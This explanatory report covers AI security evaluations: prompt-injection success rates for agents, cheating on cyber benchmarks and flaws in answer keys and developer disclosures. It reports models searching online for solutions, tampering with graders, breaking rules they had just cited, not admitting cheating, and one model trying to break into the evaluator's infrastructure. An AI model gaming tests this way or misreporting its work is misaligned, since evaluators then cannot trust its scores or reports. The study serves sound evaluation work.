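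Anthropic did publish such figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the technology news site VentureBeat reproduces them. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Repeated attempts helped attackers much less than they would have if each attempt were independent, in which case about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

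The surface (the setting where the agent works and attacks reach it) can matter even more. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, but on the graphical interface, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards. Anthropic could truthfully have advertised an attack success rate of zero for this model by citing only the coding result.

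That zero did not last, either. In May 2026 Anthropic published results for Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have improved since February, or the model may have become weaker at resisting them. Anthropic did disclose that Opus 4.8 had done worse on coding than its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7.

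Safeguards make the largest difference in the browser. Professional testers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten tries at each, and succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds a browser agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without those safeguards, so 31.5% is the more relevant figure until the company has added and tested its own.

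For Opus 5, The Decoder reports 0% with safeguards and 3.7% without, again over 129 scenarios. The smaller and cheaper Sonnet 5 did better without safeguards, at 0.93%. The Decoder doesn't say whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios, but the arithmetic indicates attempts. One scenario in 129 is 0.78% and two are 1.55%, so 0.93% cannot be a share of scenarios, while 12 of 1,290 attempts is 0.93%. The fall from 31.5% to 3.7% looks like a large improvement in the model itself, if Anthropic used equally strong attacks both times.

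### What the other developers published

VentureBeat compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8 figures with what OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by the end of May. The table adds the July figures for Opus 5 from The Decoder.

| Developer and system | Surface | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser (also coding, tool use and computer use) | Professional testers, ten tries per environment | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
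| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7% without safeguards, 0% with |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | Attacks OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None stated | None stated | "Increased resistance", without a rate |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Public benchmark | 17.6% without the tool, 1.75% with |

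OpenAI's scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, so a robustness score of 0.963 implies that about 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Opus 5's rate in the browser without safeguards is also 3.7%, but the two results aren't comparable because OpenAI used known attacks on one surface and Anthropic used different attacks on another. OpenAI's scale also makes a large change look small. The score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963, which means the implied share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteen times as high.

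Meta's 1.75% figure is for LlamaFirewall, a protective tool that developers can put around a model. The tool appears to help, since it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo by 90%. But on the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues saw the attack success rate against two other defences rise from 1% to above 95% once they adapted the attacks. Until someone publishes an adaptive test of LlamaFirewall, the 1.75% is best read as its performance against AgentDojo's attacks.

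Google disclosed the least. It called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", which might be true, but nobody can check the claim without an attack success rate. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. That contest and the Trajectory Labs evaluation are much better for comparing developers than the developers' own documents, because each put competing models through the same test. However, one of the competitors paid for the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which used attacks developed on one of that competitor's own models.

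VentureBeat rightly treats Anthropic's high published figures as a point in the company's favour. A buyer who picked the lowest figure would choose whichever developer had run the easiest test. But with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped publishing a rate for direct prompt injection (where the attacker types the instruction instead of hiding it), which makes comparison with older models harder. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the model, and acknowledged the risk: "A misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities."

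### What a fixed test can still establish

In *No Security Meter for AI*, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues that no benchmark can measure security, because security is a property of a whole system and its surroundings, while a benchmark scores only one component. Published benchmarks are also prone to contamination. The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry relied on penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a finished product. Over the following decades, the field added analysis of code and design, and eventually standards for how organisations build software. Gary McGraw, the institute's co-founder, expects AI to need a similar shift towards assessing how systems are built.

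If this is right, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but no number of failed attacks can rule one out. Nasr and colleagues apply the same logic when they refuse to call a defence robust if any adaptive attack succeeds against it. Theory also gives reason to doubt that a true zero is possible. NIST describes a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that for any finite set of rules, some prompt will always make an AI system disregard them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

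Passing a test can still be informative. Vassilev's proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not whether an attacker would need five attempts or five billion to find it, and that difference matters greatly to users. How much a pass shows depends on who was attacking. Withstanding hundreds of people competing for prize money is much better evidence of security than withstanding a list of attacks from last year. A failed test can also show less than it seems to, for instance if the testers had information that real attackers would lack.

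Even a fixed list is useful for some purposes. It can show that a new version has become worse, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5. It can also show that the easiest attacks no longer work, which matters because far more people can copy a published attack than invent one. Within limits, it can support a comparison between systems. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 failures in Auto-review must have come from at least five scenarios, since each ran only ten times. If they came from exactly five, chance would be a borderline explanation for the difference from Claude's zero (p ≈ 0.06). If they were spread over twenty or thirty, it would be a very poor one. Anthropic's article does not give the number of scenarios with at least one success, which would settle the question.

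UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, a public test of prompt injection against coding agents, is a good example of a modest fixed test. AISI states the version, which tools the agent has and that a defensive instruction is switched on. The test has 35 samples with hidden instructions and 10 harmless ones, which check for false alarms. Even if none of the 35 attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 8%, which anyone can calculate because AISI publishes the counts.

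## How much do cheating models, faulty test sets and test setup change published scores?

AI models often pass security tests by cheating, for instance by looking up the answer online instead of breaking into the target. Several evaluators reported this in 2026. Others found errors in a benchmark's answer key or got different scores for the same model by changing the software around it. In the experiment with the most detailed published counts, more than a third of the passes involved cheating, but the average score was probably only a few percentage points too high.

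### Models that cheat and don't call it wrong

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating attempted it in some of AISI's cyber exercises. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Common kinds were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The label doesn't imply that a model meant to deceive anyone.

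AISI used a language model to read the record of each attempt and flag cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified. The monitor can still miss cheating, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them.

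Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more useful, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

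In one exercise, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

These findings are all about attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much any score changed. AISI says that its staff review the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has gone undetected. That assurance also covers the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, but it depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating, which AISI warns may decline as models improve.

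### What cheating did to scores on Cybench

In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), Dreadnode, a company that sells security testing, directly measured how cheating affects scores. It gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking contests. Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard ones told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe ones listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The models could search the web in all three conditions.

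Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every transcript for signs of cheating, and a program searched the same transcripts for suspicious commands and queries. Where their results differed, the model checked again, and a person decided the cases that were still unresolved.

| Instructions | Passed | Passed without detected cheating | Share of passes with cheating | Attempts with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
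| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

(The pass rates for the standard and severe instructions follow from the paper's counts. The standard row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, whose run was invalid.)

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole baseline gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating and write that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold. This probably overstates the effect. Their method gives no credit for a task on which a model cheated, even if the model could have solved it honestly, and results from the other two conditions suggest that models often could. The fivefold case is GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks at baseline, only two of them cleanly, but solved nine cleanly under the standard instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, 8 of them cleanly, and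 solved 20 cleanly under the standard instructions, so its baseline score was a fair measure of its ability even though it had cheated on 11 tasks.

A better way to estimate the inflation is to compare the baseline pass rate with the same models' pass rate under the severe instructions, when they rarely cheated. That rate was 36.6%, or 34.4% excluding passes with detected cheating. By that comparison, the baseline score of 41.5% was 5 to 7 percentage points too high. This may be an overestimate, because the severe warning seems to have deterred some models from legitimate work. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks under the standard instructions but only 14 under the severe ones, with no cheated passes in either condition. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination once and estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks, so a drop of six is probably more than noise.

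The baseline condition is also weak evidence of whether models will break rules, since the models had a search tool and no instruction against looking up solutions. Looking them up still counts as cheating under the definition in CAISI's *Background*, which depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That definition is sensible for judging a score, because a model that downloads the answer has not demonstrated any hacking skill. The 18.6% and 8.5% figures are more relevant for judging a model's conduct. In seven attempts under the severe instructions, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

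The method raises the cheating figures by counting any search that includes the name of the original contest, even if it turns up nothing useful. It can also lower them, because a pass can look clean when the model is remembering a published solution from its training data, and the contests took place between 2022 and 2024. The software security company Endor Labs had this problem with its own benchmark. Its first results were strong, especially for Opus 4.8, but a closer look showed that some scores were too high. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) attributes this to files in the workspace that gave answers away and to models that recalled the official patches.

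Dreadnode has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that raw scores are unreliable. It also used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which is slightly awkward because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models tested and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The pattern search and human review make favouritism an unlikely explanation for that result. Kouremetis and colleagues also published the counts for every model, which lets readers question their headline.

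### Why earlier audits found 0.3% and 3.4%

Two earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, reported that models had solved a task by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs examined. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues searched existing records with a tool called Meerkat and found nearly four times as many cases as earlier audits had (*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*). Kouremetis and colleagues give the result as 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%.

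The rates differ partly because they use different denominators. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts, and the matching figure for Dreadnode's baseline is 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 attempts). Meerkat's 3.4% is a share of successful attempts, so it is comparable to Dreadnode's 37.1%. On these matched measures, Dreadnode's rate is still about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's.

Differences in models and tools account for much of the rest. The logs that CAISI searched covered 40 Cybench tasks and mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Only o3 and GPT-5 had passed by finding a solution online, four times in total, and they had to reach the web through general programming tools. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them a dedicated search tool. Dreadnode also suggests that other evaluators' default instructions may already discourage cheating. Its results support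 this, since the share of passes with cheating fell to 5.9% under the severe instructions, fairly close to Meerkat's 3.4%.

CAISI and Stein and colleagues also used stricter criteria for what counts as cheating. CAISI confirmed each successful case by hand and left out failed attempts, which it says were much more common. For example, every model in its comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none guessed right. The three percentages are therefore compatible. None of them is the rate at which models cheat on Cybench, because that rate depends on the model, the tools and the instructions.

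Cheating rates also depend on the task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server, at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded by cheating, sixteen times the rate on Cybench. Some tasks required the model to make the server unresponsive, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so models passed by overloading it instead of using the flaw. Several models found the same loopholes, so a few badly designed tasks caused much of the cheating.

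### One scoring choice and three results

When a model cheats on many of the hardest tasks, how the evaluator scores those attempts can affect the result more than the model's behavior does. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

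| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks without cheating, which Dreadnode's results suggest is often wrong. Scoring them as successes assumes it could have done all of them. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a strong model's ability. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

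METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These were software tasks, not security tests, but any evaluator faces the same choice when models cheat on its hardest tasks.

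### EVMbench and its answer key

A score can also be wrong even when the model doesn't cheat, because the test's answers are wrong or the model saw them in training. Critics made both complaints about EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best agent found 45.6% of the benchmark's 120 flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Some commentators concluded that AI would soon threaten human auditors' business.

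Two weeks later, the smart contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) said in a review that at least four of the flaws EVMbench lists as high-severity are not exploitable. One of them supposedly lets an attacker drain a contract by forcing a subtraction below zero, which wraps round to a huge number, but the contract's compiler version makes any such transaction fail. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but this is little reason to doubt its claim because other specialists can check it from the code.

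Four wrong answers out of 120 can shift a score by at most 3.3 percentage points. An agent that reports the false flaws gains credit, and an agent that correctly ignores them loses it. This would not change the leader in a later ranking of 26 set-ups, where first place found 57 flaws and second place found 45. It could change the middle of the ranking, where credit for four more flaws would lift the set-ups tied for 14th into a tie for sixth. OpenZeppelin examined only audits from after August 2025, a small part of the benchmark, and all four errors are in contracts for one project, Tempo. The error rate in the rest of the benchmark could be higher or lower.

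OpenZeppelin also criticized EVMbench for contamination. Most of the flaws it tests models on come from public audit reports from 2024 and 2025, and the tested models' training data extended to the middle of 2025. EVMbench's designers switched off web access so that agents couldn't look up the reports during the test, and added a marker that lets developers filter the benchmark out of future training data. Neither measure helps if a model has already learned from the reports.

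*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tried to prevent models from relying on memory by testing them on 22 real attacks on smart contracts that took place after every tested model's release. Seven of the eight set-ups tested on both the old and new cases found a larger share of the new flaws, though they should have done worse on these if they had been relying heavily on memory. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 47.5% on the old cases to 65.0% on the new ones, and GLM-5 rose from 20.8% to 42.9%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 37.5% to 30.0%.

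This does not rule out contamination, because the new cases may be easier. Each contains a single flaw that a real attacker exploited, while the audit reports also list subtle problems that attackers may never have exploited. A cleaner test would match old and new flaws for difficulty. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation. Contamination is a reasonable concern, but nobody has shown that it raised EVMbench scores by any particular amount.

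The results differed most on exploitation. Five agents tried to exploit each of the 22 new cases, and all 110 attempts failed, whereas the best agent in the same study scored 61.1% on EVMbench's own exploitation tasks. Peng and colleagues say this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that finding a flaw is the hard part. However, they also made the task harder by requiring agents to work from a copy of the live blockchain, without hints, and make a net profit within six hours. Because both the flaws and the conditions changed, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the lower score. It also dates from February and March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and later models, so it does not establish a limit on what current systems can do.

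Peng and colleagues have an interest here too. One works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, another did the work as an intern there, and the team advises audit firms to keep human auditors involved. They do acknowledge that their figures, like EVMbench's, count only the real flaws an agent finds and subtract nothing for false alarms, so an agent that reports almost everything as a flaw could score well.

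EVMbench's grader, at least, seems sound. It is a language model that decides whether a report describes a known flaw. 1Password's study also used a language model as a grader, but to judge whether patches were correct, which is much harder than matching a report to a known answer. When Peng and colleagues tested three language models as EVMbench-style graders on deliberately altered reports, all three accepted every valid report, and the newer two wrongly accepted only 1 of 120 incorrect ones.

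### Harness, settings and provider

EVMbench generally tested each model in its own developer's harness, so differences between models' scores could come from the harnesses. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues ran three models both in the developer's harness and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Scores were 1.7 to 5.0 points higher in OpenCode in five of six comparisons and 1.7 points lower in the sixth. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, found 37 flaws when run in Anthropic's Claude Code and 43 when run in OpenCode.

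That is weaker evidence for OpenCode than it looks, because most set-ups had a single run and a fair coin tossed six times lands heads at least five times in about 11% of cases. The size of the differences matters more than their direction. Two runs of the same model can differ by 5 points, whether because of the harness or chance, and that was enough to move Opus 4.5 from fifth place to third. A 5-point lead for one model over another in a single run therefore should not count for much.

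Other settings had similar effects. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on the exploitation tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 29.2% at its highest, although users would expect more reasoning to raise the score. Only 24 points were available, so this difference may also be noise.

The largest unexplained difference is between the two studies. EVMbench reported a score of 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex on exploitation tasks. When Peng and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks, its best score at any reasoning setting was 49.7%. They also used EVMbench's automatic grader, so faulty grading is an unlikely cause. Chance could account for a good part of a 22-point gap on such a small test, and the provider may also have contributed.

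Peng and colleagues sent all their requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various providers, the companies whose computers run the models. A provider need not be the model's developer. They cite research on unofficial access services in which performance differed from the developer's own service by up to 47%, and some services appeared to supply a different model from the one they advertised. That research does not show that OpenRouter did this, and Peng and colleagues say only that they cannot rule it out. The problem is most serious for models with downloadable weights, because many companies can run the same model differently under one name.

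Instructions are also part of the test setup, and they mattered more in Dreadnode's experiment than the harness did in this one. Changing one paragraph of the instructions cut the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 cheated from 65.2% to zero.

### Perfect scores without solving anything

An agent can get full marks on some benchmarks without attempting the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool at the University of California, Berkeley, to look for weaknesses that allow this in ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool reached a near-perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task. Most often, the agent could interfere with the grading because it shared an environment with the grader, or the grader relied on output that the agent could alter.

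The result means that readers cannot tell from a score alone whether an agent excelled or tampered with the grading. It doesn't mean that published scores on these ten benchmarks are false, because the tool was meant to find tricks. None of the ten is a security benchmark. In a real case cited by Wang and colleagues, the developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's change history.

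People can cheat as well. Stein and colleagues examined the top entry on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, and found that its harness was passing answers to the model in a text file. On two tasks the file clearly contained the exact answers. When they replaced the result of every attempt that mentioned the file with the result from the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. The 71.7% is only an estimate, because the substitution treats every mention of the file as suspect.

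Benchmark designers can fix many of these weaknesses, though a single repair is often not enough. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, nearly all the original tricks stopped working. The tool then attacked the patched versions and found new tricks, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, fewer than 10% of tasks on those four were still vulnerable, and the tool found no working trick on two of them. The other benchmarks need a redesign that separates the agent from the grader.

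A benchmark that this tool can no longer trick may still be open to other tricks, just as an agent with a zero attack success rate may still be insecure. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in ten categories of task, similarly warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take those opportunities.

Some designers and developers have already acted on findings like these. CVE-Bench's designers released a version that closes several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that models could cheat on all four agent benchmarks it uses, through leaked change histories or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked histories before running its tests and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also had a model and human reviewers check its runs, and reports that they found no significant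 cheating.

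## What do developers and model publishers leave out of their reports?

Poolside told its readers how models could cheat on the benchmarks it used. But most developers publish too little for outsiders to check a test, judging by several studies that compared many companies' documents with a fixed list of questions. In the best-known study, 12 of 13 developers had published results on their main model's capabilities. Only 4 had tested that model for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only 1 had published enough for others to repeat a risk test.

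None of these studies is limited to security claims. The closest one covers 30 AI agent products, and the companies behind 25 of them had published no results from their own safety tests.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies up to 100 points for what it disclosed about its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote reports for the index. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each item, agreed on 89.4% of the items and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could respond.

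| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
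| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Four companies reported risk results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Of these, only IBM had risk tests that others could repeat. No company reported the overlap between its training data and the test data, which readers would need to judge contamination. Critics of EVMbench could only suspect contamination.

"Risk" in this index covers everything from bias to deliberate misuse, so a company could earn the point for risk results without publishing any attack success rates. The index also measures only openness, so a developer whose model is easy to hijack could match IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, by documenting the model as well as IBM did.

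The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, and part of the drop does reflect one. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much transparency declined, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, several became stricter, and the list of companies changed.

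A company may also miss a point for information it has already disclosed. For the six companies that wrote no report, the AI agent found relevant information that the human team had overlooked, on an average of 13 indicators per company. After all 13 companies had responded to their first scores, the average score rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Part of that rise may be new disclosure, but part of it is information that careful readers had missed or misunderstood.

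The 13 companies are not a random sample, since the team approached 23 and some declined, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, all scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

### Gaps in the most detailed reports

Reed and colleagues assessed the quality of published test descriptions, which a yes-or-no index cannot measure. They examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared each chemical and biological benchmark with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. Two analysts usually judged each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could comment.

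Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and no report met the other 7. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

The companies often left out different things. For the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals. At least one company published each item, so it is hard to argue that either was impractical to publish.

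Google left out experts' scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six, the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

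Of the seven criteria that no report met, two matter most for security claims. No report fully described how testers elicited the model's best performance, and these choices can change a score substantially, as AISI's token budget did for Claude Mythos Preview. The reports also didn't state concretely what result would have overturned their conclusions, so readers cannot tell whether the developer would have called the model safe regardless of its score.

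The sample is small, and it is favourable because Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open. All three reports also predate the checklist. The comparison left out red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Much testing of resistance to attack takes that form, so the comparison is indirect evidence about security reporting. However, there is no obvious reason to expect developers to describe their hacking tests more fully than their tests for biological weapons.

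### What the makers of AI agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf, as of the end of 2025. Seven researchers each took the categories they knew best, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The team used public information and wrote to the companies, but did not test the agents.

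Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of those entries. It documented outside testing for only three agents, which were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

The index also lists seven agents for which companies described defences against prompt injection. Only five agents had any published internal safety results, so at least two of the seven had no such results to show that their defences work. Perplexity, for example, has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for its browser agent, Comet. In 2025, security researchers reported several ways of attacking Comet through hidden instructions or crafted web addresses.

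Sometimes a company discloses little more than that a test took place. HubSpot names the firm that penetration-tested its Breeze agents but gives neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the testers managed to break in.

Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, so companies got no credit for relying on the underlying model's system card. This makes the totals look worse, but it is the right choice for security because resistance to attack depends heavily on the safeguards around the model, as it did for Opus 4.8 in the browser.

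The sample excludes coding-only agents and products that companies use internally. There is also little information about why entries are blank. The researchers wrote "none" where they had confirmed that something did not exist and "none found" where they had failed to find it. Usually only the developer can confirm whether something marked "none found" exists, and the developers of just 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

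### How far outsiders fill the gaps

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 sources published later, most of them by third parties. It scored both groups on seven subjects, including bias, environmental cost and privacy. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

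The team's collection method exaggerates this contrast. The team gathered developers' reports model by model, whatever they contained, but found third-party studies largely by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those studies almost always cover the subject searched for. Some of the researchers belong to organisations whose models or evaluations were in the survey, although they applied the same procedure to all.

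The survey did not cover security, except for leaks of personal data, which it counted under privacy. The team reviewed joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI and METR but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects. The team also concluded that outsiders can measure how a released model behaves, but only the developer can report what went into it. This applies to security too, since outsiders can attack a finished agent, but only its developer knows how many internal tests it ran before choosing which to publish.

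### Open-weight models

Anyone can test a model whose weights are available for download, which partly makes up for what the publisher leaves out. But those omissions also matter more, because the people who download the model may have only the model card to go by.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched the models' documentation for words linked to risk categories in a NIST framework. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card of some kind, but the search found no term related to information security for 212.

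Even 288 is a generous count of security reporting, because a keyword search matches disclaimers as well as test results. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of cards often rely on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing the test, the failures observed or the attacks that defeat the safeguards. Many cards also omit whether the model was trained on another model's output, so people who download it cannot tell whether its refusals of certain requests were trained deliberately or picked up from elsewhere.

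The survey may miss results that a publisher put in a separate technical paper. It also counts models rather than publishers, and Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 19.2% of them, so one company's habits strongly affect the results. Still, its finding that popular models are no better documented than less popular ones is useful to anyone choosing a model. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the documentation contained.

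Companies that publish their models' weights do not consistently publish their tests. Among the five companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with open-weight flagships, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. None of those three had reported pre-release risk results by the time they released their models.

Government tests can supply some of the missing information. DeepSeek received no credit for reporting risks when it released its R1 model, but buyers could later read the results of CAISI's security tests. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the weights were public. A second test by someone else would still be useful because the US government has an interest in the result.

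Contests also supply some of the missing information. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, tied for last place in the AI Agent Index, with information in one of the eight safety fields. But buyers can get an attack success rate for Kimi K2 from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. That figure describes the model in the contest's set-up, and Moonshot's own agent product could do better or worse. No outside test can show what Moonshot measured before release.

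### What a missing result can mean

When a developer publishes no score on a test, readers cannot tell why from the omission alone. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it and disliked the result, or may have decided that the test was no longer informative. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 contain no score for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which several leading models already exceed 90. Dropping MMLU is reasonable, but the same study warns that developers may also omit scores because of cost or for strategic reasons.

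In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued 231 benchmarks across 139 releases by 11 developers. They argue that press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where developers establish what their models can do. The catalogue covers only what companies chose to highlight, so it can show that reporting is selective, but not that anyone hid a bad score.

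A survey taken on one date can also make a late report look like a missing one. Google is not among the four companies that Wan and colleagues credit with reporting risk results at release, yet Reed and colleagues found such results in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is timing, because the index required publication at release and covered models that were already flagships in May 2025, while the report that Reed and colleagues used is dated 27 June. A late report is as bad as none for someone deciding whether to adopt a model in its first weeks, but much better than none for a researcher a year later.

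Comparing editions of a company's documents is the best way to notice that it has stopped reporting something. Readers could see that Anthropic had dropped its rate for direct prompt injection with Opus 4.6 because the company had published one before. Comparing editions won't help readers notice the omission if a developer has never reported the figure.

### Vague thresholds

Developers can also publish statements too vague to check, such as Google's claim of "increased resistance" for Gemini 3. A survey that only records whether a company addressed prompt injection would count that claim as disclosure. The scoring scheme has to require specifics, such as a rate, a number of attempts or a version, to catch vague claims.

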